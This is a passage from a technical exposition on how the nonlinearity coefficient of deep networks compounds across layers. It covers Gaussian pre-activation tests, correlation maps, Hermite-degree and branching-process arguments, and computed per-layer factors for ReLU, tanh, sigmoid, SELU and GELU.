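Wolinski and Arbel (2025), in *Gaussian Pre-Activations in Neural Networks*, tested the Gaussian assumption. They passed one photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, through plain networks with 100 layers and 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons per layer, redrawing the weights 10,000 times. At every layer, they rescaled the 10,000 values of a pre-activation to mean 0 and variance 1, then measured their Kolmogorov distance from a standard Gaussian. With that many values, a distance of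 about 0.014 is enough to reject the Gaussian assumption at the usual 5% level.

Wolinski and Arbel rejected the hypothesis that pre-activations are Gaussian at all three widths for ReLU, but only at a width of 10 for tanh. They concluded that the hypothesis is mostly false for ReLU but holds for tanh in reasonably wide networks. Infinite-width theory also predicts that the correlation between different images rises towards 1 with depth, but in ReLU networks with 10 neurons per layer, some correlations between images of different classes were lower after 30 layers than after 10.

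With 10,000 values, the test can detect even a small deviation, so a rejection doesn't show that the deviation is large. For 100 layers of 1,000 neurons, the limit for ReLU implies a Kolmogorov distance of about 0.03, which means the Gaussian approximation misstates the probability of falling below any given value by at most about three percentage points. With 10 neurons per layer, the depth is ten times the width and the approximation is useless.

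The experiment also followed one image over many draws of the weights, without batch normalisation, whereas compounding depends on pre-activations being Gaussian over many images with one set of weights. Philipp and Carbonell's measurements are more direct evidence about that condition. For ReLU with batch normalisation, the measured coefficient at depth 49 was close to its predicted value.

### Exactly Gaussian narrow networks

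Wolinski and Arbel then looked for networks whose pre-activations would be Gaussian at any width. A narrow layer adds up too few terms for the central limit theorem to make the sum close to Gaussian. A sum of independent terms with the same distribution is exactly Gaussian only if each term is Gaussian. They therefore needed a weight distribution and an activation function such that $w\,\phi(z)$ is standard Gaussian whenever $z$ is.

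The usual choices of weight distribution and activation function don't work. For example, with Gaussian weights and a linear activation function, each term is the product of two independent Gaussian numbers, and the density of that product is infinite at zero. To avoid this without giving the activation function a vertical tangent, the weights must have zero density at zero. Very large weights must also be rarer than under a Gaussian, or the product would take extreme values too often.

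Wolinski and Arbel met both conditions with a symmetric Weibull distribution, under which the chance that a weight exceeds $t$ in size is $e^{-t^\theta}$, with $\theta$ greater than 2. For each $\theta$, they approximated the activation function that makes the product Gaussian. When $\theta$ is very large, almost all weights are close to 1 or −1, so multiplying by a weight does little more than flip the sign at random. This leaves a Gaussian centered at 0 unchanged, so the activation function is close to a straight line. As $\theta$ approaches 2, the function approaches an S-curve similar to tanh.

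In the same 100-layer test, when the photograph's pixels were standardised first, the version with $\theta=2.05$ stayed below the rejection threshold at all three widths. Versions with larger $\theta$ drifted away from the standard Gaussian, especially in narrow networks. Some of this drift affected only the mean and variance. After rescaling, the versions with $\theta$ of 2.05, 2.5 and 3 all passed even with 10 neurons per layer, where ReLU and tanh failed.

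The construction assumes that the pre-activations within a layer are independent, which is exactly true only in the first layer. In a simple counterexample from Wolinski and Arbel, a Gaussian input $X$ feeds two neurons with random weights of 1 or −1 and a linear activation function, so each neuron outputs $X$ or $-X$. The next neuron adds these two outputs, again with random signs. Half the time they cancel to exactly 0, which would never happen with a Gaussian. In experiments with two-layer networks with layers of equal width, the output came closer to a Gaussian as the width increased.

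The construction shows that narrow networks can have nearly Gaussian pre-activations, but it replaces both the weights and the activation function. It therefore can't be used to make the pre-activations of a narrow ReLU network Gaussian.

### Two functions that break the premise

Among the eight activation functions that Philipp and Carbonell tested in 49-layer networks with batch normalisation, two gave totals far above the prediction:

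| Activation function | Per-layer factor | Predicted total | Measured total | Measured total, per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, $s^2$ | 1.414 | $1.67\times10^{7}$ | $4.28\times10^{12}$ | 1.83 |
| Odd square, $s\cdot\lvert s\rvert$ | 1.155 | 1,009 | $1.38\times10^{11}$ | 1.71 |

The measured total is about 256,000 times the prediction for the square and 137 million times for the odd square. In networks that apply the function only once, the measured coefficients were 1.48 and 1.20, within 5% of the per-layer factors, so the prediction's failure develops with depth.

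Philipp and Carbonell attributed it to an instability in which some inputs grow in length from layer to layer while the vast majority collapse towards zero. The odd square shows how this can happen. An input's squared length at a layer is the average of its squared pre-activations over that layer's neurons. If one input has pre-activations twice as large as another's, its outputs are four times as large. So in a wide network, each layer squares the ratio between the squared lengths of two inputs.

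If this ratio starts at 1.01, it is 1.02 after one layer, 1.37 after five and about 26,600 after ten. Batch normalisation does little to stop the growth at first. It divides a neuron's pre-activations for both inputs by the same number, which leaves their ratio unchanged. It also subtracts the neuron's batch mean, but this is almost zero because the outputs of an odd function average to zero.

Eventually a few inputs dominate each batch. In the extreme case, where one input dominates a batch of 250, the normalised pre-activations at a neuron are 15.8 for that input and −0.063 for each of the others, or the same numbers with the signs reversed. Batch normalisation still guarantees a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but the distribution is no longer bell-shaped.

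For the square, subtracting the mean does change the lengths, so the calculation is slightly different. Suppose that most inputs have a squared length of 1 and one has $r$. Its outputs, after subtraction of the neuron's average of 1, have the form $rg^2-1$, where $g$ is standard Gaussian across neurons. The average square of this is $3r^2-2r+1$, compared with 2 for a typical input, so the new squared length is

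$$\frac{3r^2-2r+1}{2}.$$

This equals 1 at $r=1$, and its slope there is 2. So an input whose squared length starts 1% above the rest is about 2% above after one layer and 4% after two, much as with the odd square.

The same calculation gives a slope of about 0.46 for tanh, which flattens for large inputs, so differences in length shrink by roughly half at each layer. For ReLU the slope is 1, because doubling a pre-activation either doubles the output or leaves it at zero. Small differences in length therefore neither grow nor shrink much.

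The slope of $s^2$ is $2s$, so an input whose pre-activations have grown through this instability also has steep slopes in layer after layer. The coefficient averages the squared sensitivity over all inputs, and the few such inputs can dominate the average. This probably explains much of the excess over the prediction, which assumes that every layer has the same Gaussian mix of large and small pre-activations.

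Philipp later introduced the term Gaussian stability for the property these networks lack, and described it as a key prerequisite for infinite-width theory to make useful predictions about real networks. The square activation also has an infinite-width limit at a fixed depth, if all inputs start with equal lengths. But a layer of width $n$ introduces random differences in length of order $1/\sqrt n$, and 48 doublings multiply them by about $3\times10^{14}$. Keeping them small through the last layer would take roughly $10^{29}$ neurons per layer.

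## Why the layers' factors multiply

In a deep network, the factors of successive activation functions multiply because a layer of random weights and a normalisation come between them. Without these, the factors don't necessarily multiply. For example, applying ReLU twice in a row gives the same result as applying it once, because the first application already removes all negative values. On standard Gaussian inputs, the coefficient of the pair is therefore 1.21 rather than 1.21² ≈ 1.47.

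### Following a displacement through the network

The nonlinearity coefficient compares the predicted effect of a displacement with the spread of the outputs, and we can follow both through the network one step at a time.

By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the whole network is the product of the Jacobians of its steps. If the inputs to a layer move by $\delta$, the pre-activation of neuron $i$ moves by $u_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\delta_j$. The activation function then multiplies $u_i$ by its slope at that neuron, $\phi'(z_i)$.

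If the slope $\phi'(z_i)$ and the displacement $u_i$ are independent, the average square of their product equals the product of their average squares. They are dependent when one ReLU directly follows another, because the second has slope 1 wherever the first let the displacement through, so it blocks nothing more. Random weights between the two nearly remove this dependence. With Gaussian weights, the pre-activation $z_i=\sum_j w_{ij}a_j$ and $u_i$ are jointly Gaussian, with a covariance proportional to $\sum_j a_j\delta_j$. For a random displacement of an input with many components, this sum is small compared with the product of the norms of $a$ and $\delta$, so $z_i$ and $u_i$ are nearly independent.

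After the activation function, the corresponding sum, $\sum_i \phi(z_i)\,\phi'(z_i)\,u_i$, is also relatively small, because $u_i$ is positive as often as negative whatever the value of $z_i$. The next layer's weights are drawn independently, so the same argument applies there. A displacement that only rescales the input is an exception, but that is just one of the hundreds or thousands of directions in which an image can change.

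Let $S$ be the average of $\phi'(g)^2$ for a standard Gaussian $g$, and let $V$ be the variance of $\phi(g)$. If the weights have variance $1/n$, where $n$ is the width, the average squares per neuron change as follows:

| Step | Spread of the data | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| After batch normalisation | $1$ | $d$ |
| After the activation function | $V$ | $S\,d$ |
| After the next layer's weights | $V$ | $S\,d$ |
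| After the next batch normalisation | $1$ | $(S/V)\,d$ |

Weights of any other variance would multiply both columns by the same number, which the normalisation then cancels. At the end of the round the spread is 1 again, so the next activation function receives the same standard Gaussian inputs and has the same $S$ and $V$. The displacement keeps the extra factor $S/V$. After $N$ activation functions,

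$$\mathrm{NLC}^2=\left(\frac{S}{V}\right)^{N}.$$

The ratio $S/V$ is by definition the square of the per-layer factor, so the network's coefficient is the per-layer factor raised to the power $N$.

Philipp proved the product rule in the infinite-width limit for a broad family of fully connected networks. Their layers may use different activation functions, each contributing its own factor. In his proof, the width goes to infinity first and the number of data points afterwards, so the rule strictly concerns arbitrarily large finite samples. The limit doesn't depend on the width, and in his experiments a width of 50 was enough for a stable coefficient.

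### The correlation map

The same law follows from the way a network changes the similarity of two inputs. Suppose the pre-activations $u$ and $u'$ of a neuron for two inputs are standard Gaussians with correlation $c$. The correlation map gives the correlation of the outputs:

$$C(c)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\phi(u)\,\phi(u')]}{\mathbb{E}[\phi(u)^2]}.$$

Identical inputs give identical outputs, so $C(1)=1$. This correlation is computed without subtracting averages, so a constant in the outputs makes all inputs look more alike.

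Joudaki and Hofmann (2024) showed in *Emergence of Globally Attracting Fixed Points in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the infinite-width limit, if the correlation before a layer is $c$, the correlation after it is exactly $C(c)$. A network that applies the activation function twice therefore maps $c$ to $C(C(c))$, and each further layer applies $C$ once more.

To get the coefficient from the map, we need to turn correlations into distances. If two representations have an average square of 1 per neuron and correlation $c$, their average squared difference is $1+1-2c=2(1-c)$. Now let $C$ stand for the map of the whole network. Two inputs with correlation $1-\varepsilon$ start at a squared distance of $2\varepsilon$ and end at

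$$2\big(1-C(1-\varepsilon)\big)\approx 2\,C'(1)\,\varepsilon .$$

The network thus magnifies small squared distances by $C'(1)$. Uncorrelated inputs start at a squared distance of 2 and end at $2(1-C(0))$. If all pairs of data points are uncorrelated, the network therefore multiplies the spread of the data by $1-C(0)$. Dividing the first number by the second gives the squared coefficient:

$$\mathrm{NLC}^2=\frac{C'(1)}{1-C(0)}.$$

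For a single ReLU, $C'(1)=1$ and $C(0)=1/\pi$, so the squared coefficient is $1/(1-1/\pi)=1.467$, the square of 1.211.

The numerator multiplies from layer to layer even without normalisation. Since $C(1)=1$, the slope of $C(C(c))$ at $c=1$ is $C'(C(1))\,C'(1)=C'(1)^2$, and with $N$ layers it is $C'(1)^N$. But if $C(0)$ isn't zero and the layers aren't re-centred, inputs that start uncorrelated are correlated when they reach the second layer, so the denominator doesn't multiply in the same way and the coefficient is no longer a simple power.

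Batch normalisation solves this by subtracting each neuron's mean over the data, which has the same effect as subtracting the constant $\mathbb{E}[\phi(g)]$ from the activation function. The map of the centred function is

$$\frac{C(c)-C(0)}{1-C(0)}.$$

This map takes 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, and its slope at 1 is $C'(1)/(1-C(0))$, the square of the per-layer factor. If we compose it with itself any number of times, uncorrelated inputs therefore stay uncorrelated and the slopes at 1 multiply.

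The function $\phi(s)=s+\tfrac12(s^2-1)$, which has a squared coefficient of 4/3, makes a convenient example. For Gaussians with correlation $c$, the average of $uu'$ is $c$, the average of $(u^2-1)(u'^2-1)$ is $2c^2$, and the mixed terms average to zero. The map is therefore

$$C(c)=\frac{c+\tfrac12c^2}{1+\tfrac12}=\frac{2c+c^2}{3},$$

with $C(0)=0$ and $C'(1)=\tfrac43$, as expected. If we start with two nearly identical inputs and apply the map repeatedly, their correlation changes as follows:

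| Activation functions applied | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.959 | 0.843 | 0.530 | 0.162 |

At first the gap between the correlation and 1 grows by about a third per layer, but the growth slows as the two representations become about as far apart as those of unrelated inputs. The linear approximation leaves out this slowdown, so for 20 layers it predicts a gap of $0.01\times(4/3)^{20}$, or 3.15, while the actual gap is 0.84. Joudaki and Hofmann proved that any nonlinear activation function with $C(0)=0$ drives the correlation of two inputs towards zero exponentially fast, unless the correlation starts at exactly 1 or −1.

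The example only works at infinite width. In a real network, this function would have the same kind of instability as the square. A 1% difference in squared length between two inputs would become 1.33% after one layer and keep growing.

### The average Hermite degree

The squared per-layer factor is also an average degree, once we write the activation function as a sum of suitable polynomials. The Hermite polynomials begin with $1$, $s$, $s^2-1$ and $s^3-3s$. For a standard Gaussian input, the product of any two different ones averages to zero. Dividing the polynomial of degree $k$ by $\sqrt{k!}$ gives a version $h_k$ with an average square of 1. Any activation function whose outputs have a finite average square can be written as

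$$\phi(s)=a_0h_0(s)+a_1h_1(s)+a_2h_2(s)+\cdots$$

The constant $a_0$ is the mean output, and each term of degree $k \geq 1$ adds $a_k^2$ to the variance. Higher-degree terms oscillate more rapidly, since $h_k$ crosses zero $k$ times.

Mehler's formula, a classical identity, gives the correlations between these polynomials. If $u$ and $u'$ have correlation $c$, the average of $h_j(u)\,h_k(u')$ is $c^k$ when $j=k$ and zero otherwise. The correlation map is therefore a power series:

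$$C(c)=\frac{a_0^2+a_1^2c+a_2^2c^2+a_3^2c^3+\cdots}{a_0^2+a_1^2+a_2^2+a_3^2+\cdots}.$$

Differentiating at $c=1$ brings down a factor of $k$ from each term, while $1-C(0)$ removes the constant. The formula for the coefficient then becomes

$$(\text{per-layer factor})^2=\frac{\sum_{k\ge1}k\,a_k^2}{\sum_{k\ge1}a_k^2}.$$

This is the average Hermite degree of the activation function, with each degree weighted by its share of the variance and the constant term left out. In the example, degree 1 contributes a variance of 1 and degree 2 a variance of ½, so the average is $(1\times1+2\times\tfrac12)/1.5=\tfrac43$. ReLU's per-layer factor of 1.211 corresponds to an average degree of 1.47, and the sigmoid's factor of 1.017 corresponds to an average degree of 1.03.

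For activation functions, the degrees are all at least 1, so their average is too, and the coefficient is therefore at least 1, with equality only if there is nothing but a linear term. Without a linear term, every degree is at least 2, so the coefficient is at least √2. As Philipp pointed out, the slope of the map at the other end, $c=0$, is the linear part's share of the outputs' average square, so one curve gives both the quality of the best linear fit and the coefficient.

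The identity holds only if the activation function is continuous. For a step function, the slope formula gives 0, but the average Hermite degree is infinite because the high-degree terms shrink too slowly. The infinite value describes the function better, since an arbitrarily small change can move the input across the jump.

When we insert one polynomial into another, their degrees multiply, so the square of a cubic has degree 6. *Beyond ReLU* (Holzmüller and Schölpple, 2026) identifies which functions belong to the space associated with a wide random network. If the activation function is a polynomial of degree $m$, the space for a network with $L$ layers consists of exactly the polynomials of degree up to $m^{L-1}$, apart from some symmetric special cases. The exponent is $L-1$ because the last layer has no activation function.

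So the highest degree grows exponentially with depth, but it is a poor predictor of how a typical network behaves. ReLU and tanh also have no highest degree, because they have terms of arbitrarily high degree. The multiplication law is about the average degree, which exists for these functions too. After ten applications of the example function, the highest degree is $2^{10}=1{,}024$, while the average is $(4/3)^{10}$, or about 17.8.

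### Degrees as descendants

Highest degrees clearly multiply, but averages usually don't. Liang and Tran-Bach (2020), in *Mehler's Formula, Branching Process, and Compositional Kernels of Deep Neural Networks*, explain why they do here using the theory of branching processes, which describes how families grow. In the simplest version, a family starts with one individual, and each member independently has $k$ children with probability $p_k$.

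Liang and Tran-Bach scaled the activation function so that its squared Hermite coefficients add up to 1, and used them as the probabilities: $p_k=a_k^2$. If $Z_L$ is the number of individuals in generation $L$, they showed that the map of a network with $L$ activation functions is

$$C_L(c)=\mathbb{E}\big[c^{Z_L}\big].$$

Written out, this is a power series whose $c^k$ coefficient is the probability that generation $L$ has $k$ members. This probability is therefore the share of degree $k$ in the network's output. If each individual has $\mu$ children on average, generation $L$ has $\mu^L$ members on average, so the average degree of the network is the average degree of one layer raised to the power $L$.

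We can see why degrees behave like children by looking at a degree-2 term in the second layer. It has the form $z^2-1$, where $z=\sum_j w_ja_j$ is a weighted sum of the first layer's outputs, which we take to be centred and scaled to variance 1. Squaring the sum gives

$$z^2-1=\Big(\sum_j w_j^2a_j^2-1\Big)+2\sum_{i<j}w_iw_j\,a_ia_j .$$

In a wide layer the squares $w_j^2a_j^2$ add up to almost exactly 1, so the first bracket nearly vanishes, leaving products of two different neurons' outputs. Those neurons have independent weights and respond to nearly unrelated features of the input, so the degrees of their terms add. For example, a term of degree 1 times a term of degree 2 has degree 3. A term of degree $k$ turns into products of $k$ different neurons' outputs. Its final degree is the sum of $k$ independent draws from the first layer's degrees, just as someone's number of grandchildren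 is the sum of how many children each of their children has.

For the example function, an individual has one child with probability 2/3 and two with probability 1/3. With two layers there are two ways to end up with two grandchildren. Either a single child has two children, with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 6/27, or two children have one each, with probability 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/27. The full distribution is:

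| Degree | Share with one layer | Share with two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 12/27 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 10/27 |
| 3 | 0 | 4/27 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/27 |
| **Average degree** | **4/3** | **16/9** |

Substituting $C$ into itself gives $C(C(c))=(12c+10c^2+4c^3+c^4)/27$, which has the same shares. The average degree is $(4/3)^2$, and the coefficient of the two-layer composition is the square root of that, 4/3. With ten layers, the linear share falls to $(2/3)^{10}$, or 1.7%. Degree 1,024 requires everyone in the family to have two children, and its share is about $10^{-488}$.

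A constant term in the activation function corresponds to individuals without children, so the family can die out. Centring the function prevents this by removing the constant term. Liang and Tran-Bach noted that $\mu$ is greater than 1 for any centred nonlinear function, so the family's average size grows exponentially.

They also found how close two inputs must be for a deep network to give them similar outputs. For a centred nonlinear function whose high-degree terms shrink fast enough, the ratio $Z_L/\mu^L$ converges to a fixed distribution as $L$ grows. The outputs are therefore similar only if the inputs' correlation is within roughly $1/\mu^L$ of 1. Since the squared distance between inputs is proportional to one minus their correlation, the inputs must be within about $1/\mu^{L/2}$, or 1/NLC, of the spread of the data. This is the same scale as the amount of noise that corrupts the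 output, but this derivation uses the network's true outputs instead of assuming that the linear approximation holds that far.

### The test with 49 layers

Philipp and Carbonell's 2018 measurements of 49-layer networks test this law directly. They measured the coefficient for each network as a whole, without splitting it into layers, so the agreement below is evidence that the layers' factors multiply. They passed a batch of 250 inputs forward through the network, sent a random Gaussian signal backward from the outputs to the inputs, and combined the result with a second batch to estimate the numerator. They averaged this over 100 batches, repeated the whole procedure for ten draws of the weights, and took the median. The last column gives the 48th root of the measured total, for comparison with the per-layer factor.

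| Activation function | Per-layer factor | Predicted total | Measured total | Measured total, per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.211 | 9,793 | 7,376 | 1.204 |
| tanh | 1.085 | 50.19 | 59.9 | 1.089 |
| SELU | 1.035 | 5.21 | 7.06 | 1.042 |
| sigmoid | 1.017 | 2.25 | 3.06 | 1.024 |
| Bell curve, $e^{-s^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$ | 1.577 | $3.13\times10^{9}$ | $3.74\times10^{9}$ | 1.583 |
| Even tanh, $\tanh\lvert s\rvert$ | 2.335 | $4.76\times10^{17}$ | $4.90\times10^{17}$ | 2.336 |

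All six per-layer values are within 0.7% of the prediction, and the totals span 17 orders of magnitude. Philipp and Carbonell also tried the square and the odd square, which are not included here. The prediction fails for these two functions because their pre-activations don't stay Gaussian.

The 48th root makes the results for the flattest functions look better than they are. A sigmoid network with no nonlinearity would have a per-layer value of 1, only 2.3% below the measured 1.024. Comparing growth rates, which are the logarithms of the per-layer values, is more informative. The coefficient grew 38% faster than predicted for the sigmoid and 18% faster for SELU. The rate was within 5% of the prediction for tanh and ReLU, and within 1% for the two most nonlinear functions. The test therefore confirms the law very well where nonlinearity grows quickly, but only roughly where it grows slowly.

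The predicted totals are powers of factors rounded to three decimals. This rounding can shift them by about 2%, which is too little to explain the discrepancies. Batch normalisation accounts for a larger part, because dividing by a standard deviation that depends on the batch makes it slightly nonlinear. For a batch of $B$ independent Gaussian values, its squared coefficient is $(B-2)/(B-3)$. With 250 inputs per batch, this gives a factor of 1.002 per layer, or about 1.10 over 48 layers, which is roughly a third of the gap for SELU and the sigmoid.

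ReLU is the only function in the table whose total fell short. Finite width is a likely reason, because it creates small random differences in length that persist in ReLU networks. When lengths vary, the average squared slope of ReLU stays at ½ but the variance of its outputs rises, so the per-layer factor falls. A standard deviation of about 16% in the inputs' lengths would lower the factor from 1.211 to 1.204.

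A single depth can't show whether the growth is really exponential, but Philipp and Carbonell also measured ReLU networks with batch normalisation at seven depths, using CIFAR-10 images:

| Depth | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted, $1.211^{\,\text{depth}-1}$ | 1.21 | 2.15 | 5.60 | 14.6 | 38.0 | 99.0 | 11,859 |
| Measured | 1.22 | 2.25 | 5.97 | 15.2 | 37.7 | 95.8 | 9,952 |

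From depth 10 onwards, every additional five layers multiplied the measured coefficient by about 2.5. Between depths 10 and 50, the coefficient grew by an average factor of 1.204 per layer, the same as in the 49-layer test. Going from 25 to 50 layers multiplied it by 104, but would have only roughly doubled it if the layers' contributions added.

Philipp later compared the infinite-width predictions with measurements for his 750 fully connected designs, which varied in depth, activation function and kind of normalisation. Before training, the predictions were highly accurate except for designs with the instability of the square and the odd square. He also tried the simplest version of the rule on convolutional networks without skip connections, the links that carry a signal past some of the layers. He multiplied the factors of their centred activation functions and ignored the correlations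 between neighbouring pixels. This crude product still predicted how the measured coefficients differed between designs.

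## The factor for ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, SELU and other functions

For an activation function $\phi$ and a standard Gaussian input $s$, the per-layer factor is

$$F=\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[\phi'(s)^2]}{\mathrm{Var}\,\phi(s)}}.$$

To find the factor of any activation function, we therefore need only the mean squared slope and the variance of the output, both computed over the bell curve.

### ReLU

ReLU has slope 0 for negative inputs and slope 1 for positive ones. Half of all inputs are positive, so the mean squared slope is ½. The mean square of the output is also ½, because ReLU keeps the positive half of the inputs and $\mathbb{E}[s^2]=1$. The mean output is

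$$\int_0^\infty s\,\frac{e^{-s^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,ds=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx0.399,$$

and the variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean, or $\tfrac12-\tfrac1{2\pi}\approx0.341$. The squared factor is therefore

$$F^2=\frac{1/2}{1/2-1/(2\pi)}=\frac{\pi}{\pi-1}\approx1.467,$$

and $F\approx1.211$.

Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019) derived the same number for gradients in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*. In wide random ReLU networks with batch normalisation, the squared size of the gradients grows by a factor of $\pi/(\pi-1)$ per layer going back from the output. Normalisation keeps the spread of the signal fixed in these networks, so the nonlinearity coefficient grows at the same rate as the gradients.

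*The Disharmony between BN and ReLU Causes Gradient Explosion* (2023) explains this growth. ReLU halves the mean square of both the signal and the gradient, so without normalisation a single choice of weight variance keeps both steady. But batch normalisation first subtracts the mean output, which leaves a variance of 0.341 instead of 0.5, and then scales that variance up to 1. The same scaling applies to the gradient, where it more than makes up for the halving, so the gradient grows.

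### SELU and GELU

SELU's designers chose its constants so that standard Gaussian inputs give outputs with mean 0 and variance 1. The denominator is therefore 1, which leaves only the mean squared slope to compute. On the positive half, the slope is 1.0507, which contributes $1.0507^2/2\approx0.552$. On the negative half, the slope is $1.7581\,e^{s}$. The average of $e^{2s}$ over all inputs, with positive inputs contributing zero, is $e^2$ times the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below −2, or $7.389\times0.02275\approx0.168$. The negative half therefore contributes $1.7581^2\times0.168\approx0.520$. The total is 1.072, and the factor is its square root, 1.035.

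SELU has a corner at zero, like ReLU, but a milder one. Its slope is 1.76 just left of zero and 1.05 everywhere to the right. Further left, the slope falls gradually, to 0.65 at −1 and 0.24 at −2. ReLU's slope is 0 for half of the inputs and 1 for the other half.

GELU, the Gaussian error linear unit, is a smooth relative of ReLU that many language models use. It multiplies the input by $\Phi(s)$, the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below $s$. Large positive inputs pass almost unchanged, large negative ones become almost 0, and the curve dips slightly below zero in between. Its slope is $\Phi(s)+s\,p(s)$, where $p$ is the height of the bell curve, and both averages have exact values:

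$$\mathbb{E}[\phi'(s)^2]=\frac13+\frac{2}{3\sqrt3\,\pi}\approx0.456,\qquad \mathrm{Var}\,\phi(s)=\frac13+\frac{1}{2\sqrt3\,\pi}-\frac1{4\pi}\approx0.346.$$

The factor is $\sqrt{1.319}\approx1.148$. Over 48 layers this compounds to about 770, which lies between the predicted totals for tanh (50) and ReLU (9,793).

Philipp and Carbonell's 2018 experiments did not include GELU, and its total is probably less reliable than ReLU's. The calculation that gave a slope of 1 for differences in squared length between ReLU inputs gives about 1.06 for GELU, so a 1% difference would grow to roughly 18% over 48 layers. GELU is far less unstable than the square function, but narrow GELU networks could still differ noticeably from the prediction.

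### tanh and sigmoid

The averages for tanh and the sigmoid have no simple formulas, but numerical integration gives them to any accuracy. For tanh, the mean squared slope is 0.464 and the variance is 0.394, so the factor is 1.085. For the sigmoid, they are 0.04484 and 0.04338, which gives a factor of 1.017.

Tanh and the sigmoid are both S-curves, but the sigmoid has the lower factor because standard Gaussian inputs stay closer to the nearly straight middle of its curve. The slope of tanh falls from 1 at the centre to 0.42 at ±1 and 0.07 at ±2, and about a third of the inputs lie beyond ±1. The sigmoid flattens over twice the distance. Its slope is still 79% of its central value at ±1 and falls to 42% only at ±2, and just 5% of the inputs lie beyond ±2.

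The sigmoid is tanh stretched horizontally, halved in height and shifted up, so its factor for standard Gaussian inputs equals tanh's factor for Gaussian inputs with a standard deviation of 0.5. For Gaussian inputs with a standard deviation of 2, the sigmoid's factor is 1.085.

### Functions that rise and fall

The bell curve $e^{-s^2/2}$ is a more nonlinear activation function. Its mean output is $1/\sqrt2$ and its mean square is $1/\sqrt3$, so its variance is $1/\sqrt3-1/2\approx0.0774$. Its slope is $-s\,e^{-s^2/2}$, which has a mean square of $1/(3\sqrt3)\approx0.192$. The ratio of the slope's mean square to the variance is 2.488, and the factor is the square root of that, 1.577. Dividing the function by $\sqrt{2\pi}$, as Philipp and Carbonell did, leaves the factor unchanged.

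The even tanh function, $\tanh|s|$, shows how much the denominator matters. Its slope has the same magnitude as tanh's at every input, so the numerator is again 0.464. But it makes tanh's negative outputs positive, so $s$ and $-s$ give the same output. The variance falls from 0.394 to 0.085, and the factor therefore rises from 1.085 to 2.335.

The table's linear approximation errors come from Philipp and Carbonell, except the one for GELU, which follows from their definition. The last column gives the number of layers over which the coefficient doubles, $\ln 2/\ln F$.

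| Activation function | Mean squared slope | Output variance | Squared factor | Factor | Linear approximation error | Layers to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid | 0.04484 | 0.04338 | 1.034 | 1.017 | 0.0024 | 41 |
| SELU | 1.072 | 1 | 1.072 | 1.035 | 0.030 | 20 |
| tanh | 0.464 | 0.394 | 1.178 | 1.085 | 0.075 | 8.5 |
| GELU | 0.456 | 0.346 | 1.319 | 1.148 | 0.290 | 5.0 |
| ReLU | 0.5 | 0.341 | 1.467 | 1.211 | 0.222 | 3.6 |
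| Bell curve, $e^{-s^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$ | 0.0306 | 0.0123 | 2.488 | 1.577 | 0.155 | 1.5 |
| Even tanh | 0.464 | 0.085 | 5.45 | 2.335 | 0.276 | 0.8 |

The doubling times use the rounded factors given here. With a fourth decimal place in its factor, the sigmoid's doubling time would be 42 layers instead of 41.

Philipp and Carbonell also checked the factors in networks of depth 2, which apply the activation function only once. The median coefficients with batch normalisation were 1.03 for the sigmoid, 1.05 for SELU, 1.09 for tanh, 1.22 for ReLU, 1.61 for the bell curve and 2.34 for even tanh. All are above the calculated values, by at most 0.033. That gap is small for the bell curve, but for the sigmoid and SELU even a gap of 0.015 is a large part of the factor's excess over 1.

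### What a straight line misses

Another way to judge an activation function is by how well a straight line approximates it. The best line minimizes the average squared error over standard Gaussian inputs. Its slope is the function's average slope over those inputs, and its intercept is the function's mean output. For ReLU, the best line is $0.399+0.5\,s$, where $s$ is the input.

The linear approximation error is the mean square of the residual from this line divided by the mean square of the line itself. ReLU's output has variance 0.341, and the sloping part of the line accounts for 0.25 of it, so the residual has mean square $0.341-0.25=0.091$. The line has mean square $0.25+0.159=0.409$, where 0.159 is the square of its constant term. The error is therefore $0.091/0.409=0.222$.

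Philipp and Carbonell observed that the error is around $F-1$ for ReLU, SELU, tanh, the sigmoid and the bell curve, and took this as a sign that the factor is a meaningful measure of nonlinearity. In their figures, the two values are close for only three of the five functions. The error is 0.222 and $F-1$ is 0.211 for ReLU, compared with 0.030 and 0.035 for SELU, and 0.075 and 0.085 for tanh. For the sigmoid, the error is 0.0024 and $F-1$ is 0.017, about seven times as large. For the bell curve, the error is 0.155 and $F-1$ is 0.577.

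Much of the problem comes from the constant in the error's denominator. The sigmoid's outputs average ½, and the square of this, 0.25, is almost six times their variance. The constant therefore makes up most of what the line reproduces, which makes the error look tiny. Subtracting ½ from the sigmoid leaves its factor unchanged but raises the error from 0.0024 to 0.016. Centring ReLU raises its error from 0.222 to 0.363, so even the good match for ReLU depends on where its outputs are centred. For the square, $s^2$, the best line is the constant 1 and the error is 2. Centring the square makes the best line zero and the error infinite.

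The share of the variance that the line misses, $p$, avoids this problem, because it ignores the constant. In terms of this share, Philipp's formula for the coefficient is

$$F^2=1+p\,(N^2-1),$$

where $N$ is the nonlinearity coefficient of the missed part alone.

| Activation function | Share of variance missed, $p$ | Squared coefficient of the missed part, $N^2$ | Squared factor |
|---|---|---|---|
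| sigmoid | 1.6% | 3.12 | 1.034 |
| SELU | 2.9% | 3.44 | 1.072 |
| tanh | 7.0% | 3.56 | 1.178 |
| GELU | 27.7% | 2.15 | 1.319 |
| ReLU | 26.7% | 2.75 | 1.467 |

When $p$ is small, the formula gives $F-1\approx p\,(N^2-1)/2$, which equals $p$ if $N^2$ is 3. The sigmoid, SELU and tanh all have $N^2$ not far above 3, so their factors exceed 1 by roughly $p$, the share of variance the line misses. The sigmoid and tanh have $N^2$ near 3 because they are odd functions apart from an added constant. What remains after removing the line is therefore mostly a cubic, and the cubic Hermite polynomial has $N^2=3$.

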